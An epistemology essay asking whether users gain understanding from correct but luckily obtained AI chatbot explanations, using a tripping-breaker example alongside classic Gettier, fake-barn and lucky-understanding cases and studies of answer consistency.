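# Epistemic luck and whether users gain understanding from correct AI explanations

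## The question and the terms it needs

Epistemic luck occurs when someone's belief is true but they could easily have been wrong. Most philosophers hold that this luck rules out knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes several epistemologists who say that a lucky guess is not knowledge. Philosophers agree much less about whether epistemic luck also rules out understanding, and the question has become practical now that people ask AI systems why things happen. A person may get a correct explanation and believe it, even though the system could easily have given a wrong one that the person would have believed just as readily. Does this person understand why the thing happened?

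The question is whether the user gains understanding. Whether the AI system itself understands anything is a separate dispute, and people on either side of it can still ask about the user.

### A breaker that trips

For example, a user has a space heater and a hair dryer on the same 120-volt circuit. Its 15-amp breaker cuts the power when too much current flows. Whenever the user turns on the dryer while the heater is running, the power goes off. The user copies the wattages from the two labels into a chatbot and asks why. The answer is that the two appliances together overload the circuit.

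Current is power divided by voltage, so the 1,500-watt heater draws 1,500 ÷ 120 = 12.5 amps and the 1,200-watt dryer draws 1,200 ÷ 120 = 10 amps. Together they draw 22.5 amps, which is 7.5 more than the breaker's 15-amp rating. Each draws less than 15 amps, so neither trips the breaker by itself.

Someone who takes this in can work out things the chatbot never mentioned. If the dryer drew only 2 amps, the total would be 14.5 and the breaker would not trip. There is also a rival explanation. A fault in the dryer, such as a damaged cord, can trip a breaker too, and to the user the two causes look the same: dryer on, power off. Running the dryer alone tells them apart. A sound dryer draws its 10 amps and keeps going, while a dryer with that kind of fault trips the breaker even with the heater off. (An intermittent fault could slip past one such test, so a careful user would repeat it.)

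Suppose the overload really is the cause, and the user believed the answer and moved the heater to another room without running a test or doing any arithmetic. Suppose also that if the question had been worded slightly differently, the same chatbot's answer would have been, just as confidently, that the dryer was faulty, and the user would have believed that and bought a new dryer. As it happened, everything the user believes about the breaker is true.

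### Knowledge and safety

The user may at first seem to know why the breaker trips, since the belief is true and the user had some reason to trust the chatbot. This judgment relies on the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, under which a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, critics of this analysis were the first to spell it out, in the twentieth century.

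*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gives the standard counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of its two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. Smith's conclusion is true and he has good reasons for it, but he does not know it, because what makes it true is the number of coins in his own pocket, which he never counted.

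One influential view is that Smith lacks knowledge because the belief isn't safe. A belief is safe if it would also be true in most nearby situations where the person forms it in the same way. If Smith's own pocket had held nine coins, Smith would have reasoned the same way and been wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares three philosophers' versions of safety. Timothy Williamson holds that if one knows, "one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". Ernest Sosa requires that if the person were to believe the thing, it would be true. Both versions rule out error in every close situation. Duncan Pritchard's rules it out in the closest situations but tolerates a few errors slightly further out.

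The difference matters for any source that sometimes errs. If changing one word of the user's question would have produced a wrong answer, the belief about the breaker is unsafe on all three versions. If only a strangely worded question would have produced one, the belief may still be safe on Pritchard's version, while on the two stricter versions its safety depends on whether the strange wording counts as "close".

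Much also depends on what "in the same way" covers. The user's way of forming the belief might be asking a chatbot, asking this chatbot, or asking this chatbot about a household circuit with the wattages supplied. The wider the description, the more errors fall under it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we should not expect a precise rule for which situations count as close, and Williamson thinks nobody can apply safety to a case without already relying on some judgement about whether the person knows. So safety explains well what is wrong with a lucky belief, but it will not settle disputed cases mechanically.

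An arithmetical truth such as 12.5 + 10 = 22.5 could not have been false, so a belief in it is trivially safe even if it comes from a coin toss. Pritchard therefore also considers the other beliefs the same method could have produced. If the chatbot could easily have given 20.5 as the sum, and the user would have accepted it, then the user's belief in the correct sum is unsafe.

Safety differs from statistical reliability, and *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) bases an argument about AI on the difference. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but they do not know it, because the belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. Reading the result in a respected newspaper does give knowledge, because such papers take care not to misprint it. Pritchard likens trusting generative AI to relying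 on the odds, because its output is usually accurate but can easily be false. On this view, merely trusting the output does not give a user knowledge, though a user who checks it can still come to know.

This seems too sweeping as a verdict on all AI output. Pritchard argues mainly from these systems' tendency to fabricate facts and sources, which varies greatly with the question. A current model may well give the overload answer under any sensible wording, and a user who relies on it for such questions would then have a safe belief. The fragility that Pritchard takes to be general is part of the breaker case only by stipulation.

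### Testimony from a machine

The user gets the explanation through testimony, which means forming a belief from what a source says. The usual examples involve human speakers, and Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, points out that talking devices challenge theories built around them. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, reads Freiman as placing AI testimony between people and technological objects. Pritchard places it nearer the objects. On this view, generative AI does not believe what it outputs, and in that respect it resembles a thermometer more than a liar.

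The breaker case depends little on whether an AI is a speaker. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) treats a chatbot's sentences as candidates for ordinary meaning and truth without assuming that the chatbot performs a speech act. Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, works with outputs that users treat as "testimony-like". One can speak of AI testimony in that sense without settling whether an AI is a speaker.

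It is harder to settle whether testimony can pass on understanding as well as knowledge. A friend who tells you that the next train comes at 4:15 gives you knowledge of it just by telling you. Myles Burnyeat, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), denied that understanding passes from speaker to hearer this way. A teacher can explain diabetes well to a class that still fails to see how the parts connect. Stephen Grimm counters that a colleague who explains a late arrival with the one word "traffic" seems to give the hearer understanding immediately. But the hearer already knows how traffic affects a journey. Similarly, "overload" will give understanding to a user who knows that currents on a circuit add up, but perhaps very little to one who does not.

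### Understanding why

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding that something is so, which is close to knowledge, from understanding why something happened and from understanding a whole subject. The breaker user asked to understand why something happened. Understanding a whole subject, such as household electricity, involves much more. It comes in degrees, and many philosophers think a person can have it despite some false beliefs. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives the example of a child who thinks that humans descended from apes, which is not strictly true, but who still has some grasp of evolution.

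Nearly everyone who writes on understanding why requires the explanation to be correct. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, gives an example similar to the breaker case. You find the refrigerator warm and dark, notice that it is unplugged, and think you understand why it stopped. In fact it had a short circuit, and someone unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. You do not understand why the refrigerator stopped, however clear the matter seems to you. By the same standard, a breaker user who got the faulty-dryer answer would not understand either, though they would feel no different from a user who did.

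Understanding why requires both a correct explanation and grasp, which is the ability to use the explanation, for example to answer what-if questions such as the one about the 2-amp dryer. The philosopher Alison Hills observes that someone can accept a sentence containing "because" on another person's word with only a dim sense of how its two halves connect. Grasp separates understanding why from explanatory knowledge, which is knowing that a given explanation is correct. A tenant who hears "overload" from a good electrician but has no idea what an amp is may have the knowledge without the understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar example from Pritchard. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes the tides knows why they rise and fall, but will keep asking until it is clear how the pull produces them.

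### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

The tenant's case shows that understanding can require more than knowledge. Philosophers disagree about whether it always includes knowledge. Reductionists, who think it does, have been strongest in the philosophy of science. On one view, which Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* traces back at least to Aristotle, we go from knowing that the coffee spilled to understanding why it spilled when we learn the cause. Peter Lipton called understanding "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Grimm wrote in 2006 that in epistemology, by contrast, virtually every major figure who had thought seriously about understanding denied that it was a kind of knowledge.

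The anti-reductionists' arguments vary in strength. Linda Zagzebski held that understanding is transparent, so nobody can understand without understanding that they understand, whereas people can know without knowing that they know. The refrigerator example counts against this, since from the inside the mistaken person is in the same position as someone who has it right. Others argue that understanding requires grasp, which ordinary knowledge lacks. Reductionists reply that knowledge requires abilities too, since to know that a traffic light is red, I must be able to tell when it is not. Even if grasp is something extra, understanding could still be knowledge with grasp added, just as a square is a rectangle with equal sides.

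Luck is a better test because it lets us look for understanding without knowledge. If understanding why is a kind of knowledge, as the reductionist claims, then no one can understand why something happened without knowing why. One clear case of someone who understands why, but whose belief is too lucky to be knowledge, would refute the reductionist. The breaker user could be such a case, if we add that the user can do the arithmetic and answer the what-if questions.

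Jonathan Kvanvig would say that this user understands, because he thinks understanding depends on how a person fits true beliefs together, not on how those beliefs came to be true. Grimm argues that understanding requires the same link to the facts as knowledge, so a link too weak for one is too weak for the other. Pritchard and Hills take a position in between. They hold that a person can still understand when the luck lies only in the surroundings, but not when it breaks the link between the fact and the person's grounds (the reasons or evidence for accepting the explanation).

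On the simplest reductionist view, understanding something is just knowing an explanation of it. Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, notes that if this were true, a suitably accurate chatbot could trivially be a source of understanding. Baggio takes this as a reason to reject the view, since software that produced barely intelligible explanations would then give understanding to anyone who believed them. But Malfatti's conclusion applies to a system that delivers its answers "reliably, non-luckily". The breaker user's chatbot does not, so even this view doesn't settle whether that user gains understanding.

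### Explaining the breaker and explaining the answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers fit the model to a very large body of writing, then train it further towards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. This makes true answers common, but no step in the process checks the finished sentence against the wiring in the user's wall. "Your dryer has a damaged cord" is as fluent and as typical of electricians' advice as "your circuit is overloaded". Many systems can also run a calculation or a web search, which removes some errors, although the model may still set up the wrong calculation or misinterpret the result.

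Suppose the user asks the chatbot how it reached its answer, and it replies that it added the two currents and compared the sum with the breaker's rating. This reply is a self-explanation, an account of how the model arrived at its output. It can be false even when the explanation of the breaker is correct. The model may not have added anything, and may have produced "overload" because that word so often appears with heaters, dryers and tripping breakers. A self-explanation can also be true when the explanation of the breaker is wrong, because a model can accurately report steps that contain a mistake.

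*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) discusses a related mismatch, in which a model acts correctly but gives an incorrect explanation, and classes it as a form of epistemic luck. The paper borrows Sosa's distinction between a performance that succeeds through competence and one that merely succeeds. To understand why the breaker trips, the user needs a correct account of the circuit, and can have one while holding false beliefs about the chatbot. How the model actually reached its answer still matters, because it is evidence of how easily the answer could have been wrong.

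## Telling intervening luck from environmental luck in an AI answer

The breaker user believed a correct explanation that could easily have been wrong. The luck may lie in how the answer came about, or only in the wrong answers the user could easily have received instead. Philosophers developed this distinction using two older cases, one about a sheep and one about a barn.

### The sheep and the barn

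In Roderick Chisholm's case, you look into a field, see a shaggy dog that looks like a sheep, and conclude that there is a sheep in the field. Your belief is true because a real sheep is standing out of sight behind the dog, but that sheep played no part in forming your belief.

Carl Ginet thought up the second case and Alvin Goldman published it in 1976. Henry, driving through the countryside, looks at a barn in plain view and believes that it is a barn. He is right, and his eyes are working well. He doesn't know that the locals have filled the area with barn façades that look real from the road, or that he happens to be looking at the only real barn. If he had looked at almost any other apparent barn there, he would have been wrong.

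Pritchard explains the difference with an archer in *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010). A skilled archer shoots, one freak gust blows the arrow off course, a second blows it back, and it hits the target. On another day there is no wind, but every target except the chosen one has a hidden force field that would have repelled the arrow. The archer could easily have missed on either day. Pritchard credits only the hit on the windless day to the archer's skill, because nothing came between the skill and the hit. The gusts are intervening luck, like the hidden sheep, and the force fields are environmental luck, like the façades.

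Evidential luck is luck in getting good evidence, and philosophers usually treat it as harmless. Suppose the wattage on the dryer's label had almost worn away and the user could only just read it. The user was lucky to get the number, but can reason from it as well as anyone. Evidential luck is easy to confuse with environmental luck, since Henry was also lucky in what he happened to see. One way to separate them is to ask what would have happened without the luck. The user would have had no number and so no belief about the current, while Henry would have had a false belief.

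### Do people deny knowledge among the fakes?

Hardly anyone thinks that you know there is a sheep in the field. Many philosophers say that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn either, but this verdict is less secure. Boyd, in *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding*, names Sosa as a notable exception, since Sosa distinguishes two kinds of knowledge and holds that one is compatible with environmental luck. Murata (2024), in *Epistemic luck in Goldman cases*, argues that environmental luck does not undermine knowledge in the way that intervening luck does. A safety condition on knowledge can't settle the matter alone, because one of the main reasons for accepting it is that it implies Henry doesn't know.

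Ordinary people mostly side with the dissenters. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, questioned 234 people in public places in New Jersey and New York. In the story they used, a father points out a real house to his son in an area where townspeople have put up façades to replace houses that a tornado destroyed. Participants rated whether the father knew it was a house, from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows"). The average was 4.1 if he had not yet passed any façades and 4.5 if he had passed many. When the question was about a cow in an area with no fake cows, the averages were just above 5. The façades may have lowered the ratings a little, but people still leaned towards saying that he knew.

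Older participants in that study were less likely to say that the father knew. In *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021) gave the story to a new group and found no such age difference. In that group, 65.8% said that the father knew, and those who did were more likely to hold a subjectivist view of knowledge, roughly that knowing depends on how things seem to the person. Some of them may therefore have meant only that the father had every reason to feel sure.

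A third experiment comes closer to comparing the two kinds of luck. Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw, in *Knowledge and Luck* (2015), told participants about an ecologist who sees a ground squirrel with red markings and records that there is at least one in the area. When there were no lookalikes in the area, 81% said the ecologist knew this. When similar-looking prairie dogs had invaded but the animal was still a squirrel, 67% did. When the animal was a prairie dog, only 16% did. Each story had about 45 participants, so the gap between 81% and 67% could be chance or a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. Hall, Schmidt and Wagge (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the comparison in many laboratories and cultures. They expected no difference between the lucky case and the ordinary case but found one.

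Lookalikes probably make people somewhat less willing to say that someone knows something, while luck that changes why a belief is true makes them much less willing. Popular opinion doesn't decide what knowledge is, but whether environmental luck rules out knowledge is much more open to dispute than whether intervening luck does. Someone judging an AI user should therefore not conclude that the user lacks knowledge just because the answer could easily have been wrong.

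### Two questions about an answer

The first step with an AI answer is to find out what produced it. In the breaker case, the relevant facts are the two wattages and the breaker's rating. If the answer depended on these facts, changing them should change it. The user can ask the question again with a 240-watt travel dryer, which draws too little power to overload the circuit. A sound answer will no longer give an overload as the cause. Evidence from inside the model can also help, and a later section covers it.

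The next step is to check what the same way of asking would have produced in similar cases. This time the user keeps the facts fixed and varies only irrelevant details. They might write "blow dryer" for "hair dryer", list the appliances in a different order, or ask the same question again, since the software picks each token partly by chance. A sound answer should stay the same across these variations.

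Earlier parts of the conversation also count. The test prompts in *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) include unrelated exchanges and pushback, such as a claim that a trusted reference gives a different answer. A user who already suspects the dryer will probably mention it, so a question that includes "I think the dryer is broken" is a very close neighbour of the one the user typed. If the AI changes its answer to fit that suggestion, the original answer was fragile.

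The two tests can give different results. For example, a chatbot that answered "overload" to every question about breakers would fail the first test but do perfectly on the second.

### Three versions of the breaker case

Suppose first that the chatbot's developers have set it up to attach a standard warning about overloaded circuits to any question that mentions a space heater, and that this time the warning is the whole answer. The wattages had no effect on the warning, which would have appeared even if the dryer had a damaged cord. The user takes it as a diagnosis of this circuit, and it happens to be correct, so this is intervening luck, as in the sheep case.

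Other stock replies tend to be right for a reason. Suppose a model outputs "overload" because most of the electricians' advice in its training text attributes trips like this one to overloads. Although the reply still doesn't depend on the wattages, the user's position is closer to that of Pritchard's ticket holder, who relies on the odds. How close it is to the sheep case depends on how much of the relevant experience the stock reply reflects.

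Safety alone can miss the luck in the first version. The wattages are the same in all the nearby situations, so the circuit really is overloaded in each of them and the belief "it's an overload" is true, whatever produced it. The same problem came up with arithmetic, and it can be fixed the same way, by considering the other beliefs that the method could have produced. The neighbour, who has a heater and a 240-watt dryer, would get the same warning and be misled.

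In the second version, the model adds the two currents, compares the sum with the breaker's rating and gives the overload answer for that reason. But if the user had written "blow dryer", the answer would have blamed the cord. The luck is environmental because the model reaches this answer from the wattages, and the errors occur only with similar wordings of the question. In the barn case, however, Henry's eyesight is fine and the trouble is in the landscape, whereas here the trouble is in the source itself. If most rewordings lead to a wrong answer, the correct one starts to look like an accident too, just as an archer who usually misses a shot gets little credit for hitting it once. If only one or two do, it is better to speak of a skill with gaps.

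The third version is the closest to the barn case. An app store lists twenty chatbots with similar names and icons, and the user taps one without looking. It is the only one that answers questions about household circuits correctly, under any sensible wording. Any of the other nineteen would have wrongly given the dryer as the cause.

### What counts as "the same way"

The verdict on each version depends on how one describes the user's method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* uses the footballer Lionel Messi to illustrate the general problem. He is likely to score in a match, but unlikely to score if he is injured. A goal he scores while injured looks lucky only if the description mentions the injury. Murata finds a fault of this kind in how Pritchard's theory specifies the starting conditions to hold fixed when judging luck.

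The table applies four descriptions of the method to the three versions.

| "The same way" means | Stock reply | Sound answer, fragile model | Sound model among bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model, this exact wording | Safe | Safe, if repeats agree | Safe |
| This model, any sensible wording | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| This model, any household circuit | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Any chatbot in the store | Depends on the others | Unsafe | Unsafe |

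The exact wording of the question is too narrow a description of the user's method. It describes what actually happened, but nobody chooses "hair dryer" over "blow dryer" to get a more accurate answer, and the user would have trusted the reply to either. Fixing the software's random choices as well would leave only one possible answer, so any correct answer would count as safe. A habit such as always supplying the wattages should stay fixed, because it is part of the user's method.

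Whether other chatbots count in judging environmental luck depends on how the user chose the one they asked. If someone has relied on one model for a year because its repair advice kept working, their method is asking that model. Someone who opens whatever chatbot is at hand is using the broader method of asking a chatbot, so the unreliable ones in the app store count against the belief. Even "this model" can be too vague, because many models have a setting for how much intermediate reasoning they do before answering, and a lower setting can produce many more errors.

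The topic should include similar circuits, since otherwise the stock reply would count as safe. It shouldn't include everything the chatbot can answer, because mistakes about singers' birthdays give the user little reason to think that the belief about the breaker could easily have been false. It also shouldn't be limited to the questions the chatbot happens to get right, since that would make every correct answer safe by definition.

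A workable rule is to hold fixed what the user relied on and vary whatever could easily have been different. If two reasonable descriptions give different verdicts, as they do for the user in the app store, the judge should report both: the answer is safe as an answer from this model but unsafe as an answer from a chatbot.

### How often correct answers are fragile

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how consistently AI models answer correctly. They wrote 136 families of four prompts each, on tasks such as counting objects in a picture, following a simple rule or spotting a false premise. The prompts in a family differ in names, order or layout but test the same skill at the same difficulty. The team ran each prompt six times on 18 models, without web search or other tools. They then calculated how often a model would be right on a single try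 and how often it would be right on all of sixteen tries, four for each prompt in a family.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they were right on all sixteen tries only 86% of the time.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many correct answers are fragile. For the five best models, an answer picked at random from a set of sixteen is correct 96.9% of the time on average, and all sixteen are correct 85.8% of the time. So in 11.1% of cases, the chosen answer is correct but at least one of the other fifteen is not. Dividing 11.1 by 96.9 gives about 11%, so roughly one correct answer in nine is fragile in this sense. The share is 5.5% for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 73% for the weakest of the 18, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which was right on 69% of single tries.

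These numbers also depend on the method. If the wording stays fixed and only the repeats count, the five best models' share of fragile answers falls from 11.4% to about 1.4%. Part of the difference arises because a model has more chances to fail in sixteen tries than in four, but the wording also matters. In most families where one of the twelve best models failed at all, it failed on one prompt and got the other three right on every run. Often, many models fail on the same prompt. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three prompts caused few errors. Asking a second chatbot in the same words may therefore reproduce the first one's mistake.

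GPT-6.2 Astra was also more consistently right with more reasoning effort, answering correctly on all sixteen tries 74% of the time at its lowest setting and 92% of the time at its highest.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one of their test models fail, so the exam probably overstates how fragile ordinary answers are. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the breaker question needs no image. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 98.3% of the arithmetic and rule-following prompts correctly on all sixteen tries, so at most 1.7% could have had fragile answers. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original prompts right, although nobody tested them on repeats or variants.

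The estimate would be only a proxy for safety even with a perfect sample of questions. It counts a single failure in sixteen tries, which Pritchard's version of safety might tolerate. It also treats every variant as equally close, although a user might easily have typed one and would never have typed another. And it leaves out the user, who may not believe a wrong answer. The Anthropic models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the Google models in 14% and the OpenAI models in 7%. A reader who takes such hedges seriously would be misled less often than the raw error count suggests. (The team didn't check how often the models also hedge when they are right, so a hedge may not be much of a warning.)

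The exam also doesn't grade explanations, and a model can give the same answer each time by repeating a stock reply. In 8% of the wrong responses, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise and missed the changed detail. When the puzzle is the familiar one, the same habit gives the right answer, and the score can't distinguish it from careful reading. Consistency is therefore much weaker evidence about intervening luck than about environmental luck.

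### When the advice works and the explanation is wrong

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* reports an experiment in which a language model tried to speed up programs by adjusting how a compiler translated them for the processor. The model had only a few summary measurements to go on and had to give a reason for each change. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but its reasons matched the measurements only 41% of the time. For one program, the model's reason was that the change would reduce cache misses, which are delays in fetching data from memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed. The paper argues by analogy with Gettier's cases that this is epistemic luck.

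The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the lucky belief in Gettier's cases and in the sheep case is true, while the explanation here is false. The choice of change did succeed, but the paper's account is that it succeeded because the model's training text contains rules of thumb that really work. A mechanic who fixes engines by experience and explains them badly is not fixing them by luck. If that account is right, a wrong explanation alongside a good choice shows that the model can't explain its skill, but doesn't show whether the choice was lucky.

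The neighbouring attempts are better evidence of luck. A method that fails 28% of the time is far from safe. An appendix to the paper also reports average success rates of 33% when the model could see its last five attempts and 20% when it could see its last ten. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures with the 72% success rate. If the lower rates are more accurate, a successful change could very easily have been a failure. The paper would then be right to speak of luck, but the reason would be that the model's choices were unreliable, regardless of the explanations it gave.

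A working fix does not prove that the explanation for it is correct. Suppose the chatbot had recommended that the breaker user move the heater because heaters and dryers "interfere with each other". The advice would have worked, and the user could have come to know that moving the heater stops the trips, but would still have been wrong about why.

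## Deciding whether an unreliable environment takes understanding away

Many philosophers think that environmental luck rules out knowledge. If it doesn't also rule out understanding, a user who happens to pick the one reliable chatbot among twenty could understand why the breaker trips without knowing why. Philosophers have debated this possibility using a small set of invented cases, and they disagree about who understands in these cases and whether some of them involve environmental luck at all.

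### The one accurate book

Jonathan Kvanvig started the debate in 2003 with an example. A reader has learned from a book about the Comanche's dominance of the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth century to the late nineteenth, and answers every question about it correctly from memory. But most books on the subject are wrong, and the reader picked an accurate one by chance, with no reason to prefer it to the others.

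Kvanvig grants that the reader's beliefs are too accidental to be knowledge on the usual theories. He still thinks the reader understands, even if by luck, because the beliefs are true and the reader sees how they fit together.

Grimm replies that Kvanvig hasn't told us enough about the book. If its author did shoddy research and hit on the truth by accident, Grimm thinks the reader gets neither knowledge nor understanding (the next section deals with such sources). If the author is a careful expert and only the other books are unreliable, the reader can understand, but Grimm thinks the reader can know as well.

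Grimm supports this with an example from John Hawthorne. Six children each pick one of six books at random and look up the capital of Austria. Only one book is right. One child learns "Belgrade", another "Lisbon" and another "Vienna". When Hawthorne asks people which child knows the capital, they choose the one who learned "Vienna". That child was lucky to pick the good book, but its author didn't get the city right by luck.

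Grimm then makes the luck more noticeable. Suppose the reader has already read twenty books on other subjects, such as dinosaurs and space exploration, and believed every word, although all of them were full of falsehoods. The next book is the accurate one about the Comanche. We are now less willing to say the reader knows why the Comanche dominated the plains, and Grimm finds that we are also less willing to say the reader understands why. If the two judgements always change together, the case gives no reason to think understanding can exist without knowledge.

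This last step depends on sharing Grimm's reaction, and a reader could reasonably disagree with him. The twenty bad books show that the person who read them will believe anything in print, which is a good reason to distrust that person's next opinion. But if the person can explain what gave the Comanche their advantage and what would have removed it, their false beliefs about dinosaurs don't seem to make that explanation any worse.

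### The firefighter among the partygoers

In Pritchard's best-known case, Nero comes home to find his house in flames and asks a firefighter what caused the fire. She correctly tells him that it was a faulty breaker box. Nero doesn't know that most of the people nearby who look like firefighters are on their way to a costume party. He could easily have asked one of them, who would have given him a false answer without admitting to being in costume.

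Pritchard thinks that Nero doesn't know why his house is burning but does understand why. Belkoniene (2022), in *Reassessing Lucky Understanding*, quotes the main reason: Nero has "all the true beliefs required for understanding why his house burned down". Pritchard adds that Nero also acquired his understanding in the right way, since he asked a real firefighter who knew the cause. It is hard to see how the people he didn't ask could take it away from him. (If he had asked a partygoer who happened to guess right, Pritchard would say that he doesn't understand.)

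This verdict rests on a theory of achievement, the same one that credits the archer's hit on the windless day to skill despite the hidden force fields. In *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019) describe a cognitive achievement as a success, typically a true belief, that is mainly due to the person's own ability. If understanding is an achievement of this kind and knowledge is not, then environmental luck can take away a person's knowledge without taking away their understanding.

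The theory fits the archer better than it fits Nero. Carter and colleagues contrast someone who works out a mathematical puzzle with someone who looks up the answer at the back of the book. Nero seems more like the second person. The firefighter found the cause, and Nero's contribution, if he made one, was to use what he already knew about electricity to see how a faulty breaker box could start a fire. A chatbot user is in Nero's position. Pritchard's argument therefore supports the claim that a user understands if they work out how two currents add up to an overload, but gives that claim little support if they can only repeat the word "overload".

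### Was Nero only lucky in his evidence?

Christoph Kelp noticed a difference between Nero and Henry, the driver among the barn façades. If Henry had looked at a façade, he would have formed the same belief, "that's a barn", and it would have been false. If Nero had asked a partygoer, he would have formed a different belief, perhaps that an arsonist started the fire.

Khalifa (2013), in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, turns this difference into a requirement. A belief is environmentally lucky only if, in some nearby situation, a lookalike fact would have led the person to hold the same belief, and it would have been false. Nero's case doesn't meet the requirement. He could easily have received different testimony, so Khalifa classes his luck as evidential. Khalifa compares him to a bystander at a bank robbery who recognises Jesse James when the robber's mask slips. The bystander was lucky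 to get such good evidence, but knows who robbed the bank. If Nero is like the bystander, he may know why his house is burning, in which case he is no longer an example of understanding without knowledge.

Paulina Sliwa and Amber Riaz both think that understanding is a kind of knowledge, and they defend this view in a similar way. Sliwa compares Kvanvig's reader to a detective who solves a murder after spotting a clue that anyone might have missed. Boyd replies in *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding* that the detective was never in danger of believing anything false about the clue, because if he had missed it, he would have had no belief about it. Nero and Kvanvig's reader, however, were in danger of believing something false.

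Boyd's reply seems right. Without the luck, Nero and Henry would both have had a false belief, whereas the bystander would have had no belief, so Nero's case is more like Henry's. Khalifa's requirement also gives the wrong result for arithmetic, where someone can be lucky to believe a correct sum because the same source could easily have given them a wrong one.

Whichever side is right in this dispute about the type of luck, the mere existence of a worse chatbot does not take away a user's understanding. Suppose the user could easily have opened such a chatbot and wrongly concluded from its answer that the dryer's cord was damaged. If Khalifa and Kelp are right about Nero, this luck is harmless, and the user can both know and understand why the breaker trips. If they are wrong, the user may lack knowledge, but Pritchard's argument that understanding survives still applies.

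Khalifa has another doubt about Nero, unrelated to the partygoers. Khalifa thinks understanding requires the ability to evaluate explanations, which means working out what evidence each possible cause would have left, comparing it with the actual evidence, and eliminating the causes that don't fit. Nero seems to have accepted the first answer he got.

Khalifa uses two more imaginary people to argue that this ability matters. Tommy can tell real firefighters from fake ones but can't tell a good explanation of a fire from a bad one. Mira can recognise a correct explanation whoever gives it, even though she can't tell who is a real firefighter. Khalifa is sure that Mira can understand why her house caught fire and doubts that Tommy can.

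The chatbot user who corresponds to Tommy always picks a good model but would believe any mistake it made. Mira's counterpart opens whichever app is nearest, but she would reject "damaged cord" as the explanation after seeing the dryer run normally with the heater off. She is better protected against error and has a better idea of what makes breakers trip. Still, few people could rule out every rival explanation of an everyday event. Khalifa allows for this by letting the standard vary with context, so a layperson needs to rule out fewer rivals than a scientist does.

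### The chestnut on the anvil

To meet Khalifa's requirement, a case must involve someone who could easily have believed the same explanation when it was false. Grimm had already described such a case. A blacksmith heats his anvil until chestnuts placed on it burst. For fun, he touches each chestnut with his hammer just as it bursts, so that to a visitor it looks as if the hammer broke it. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer really does shatter the chestnut. Becky sees this and concludes that the hammer broke it.

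Becky is right, but on almost any other day she would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Grimm thinks that if she would have misidentified the cause 99 times out of 100, we should deny that she understands the one time she gets it right. He compares her to a driver who passes a real barn after hours of looking at fakes.

Kevin Morris, who defends lucky understanding, suggests that reactions like Grimm's arise because we don't separate knowing from understanding very carefully in ordinary talk. We may notice that someone lacks knowledge and wrongly deny them understanding too. Boyd objects that this explanation assumes that knowledge and understanding are different, which is the point in dispute.

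### What the luck has to be about

Boyd agrees with Grimm that environmental luck can destroy understanding, but thinks most of the cases test the wrong thing. It makes sense to ask whether a single belief could easily have been false when the topic is knowledge, but understanding concerns how several things are connected. In Boyd's example, a cat knocks a wine glass onto a tiled floor. To understand why the glass broke, one must see how the fragile glass, the hard floor, the fall and the cat fit together. Boyd calls this a mental representation of a relational structure, meaning a picture of what depends on what. Understanding is threatened when that whole picture is accurate by luck.

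Nero isn't lucky in this way. Given what the firefighter told him, he would always have connected the breaker box to the fire correctly. If he had asked a partygoer, he would have started from different beliefs, which Boyd treats as different circumstances. Boyd compares Nero to a man who narrowly escapes an assassin and then sees a turtle. The man is lucky to be alive to see it, but he does know it is there. So Boyd accepts that both Nero and the Comanche reader can understand.

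Boyd's own case is meant to put the luck in the right place. Claudius walks through Rome and finds every house in his neighbourhood on fire. He stops at Nero's house and asks an electrician what caused the fire. The electrician, who is honest and competent and has no impostors nearby, correctly answers that it was a faulty breaker box. From what he knows about electricity, Claudius correctly infers that without a working breaker box to control the current, the wires overheated and set fire to the wood around them.

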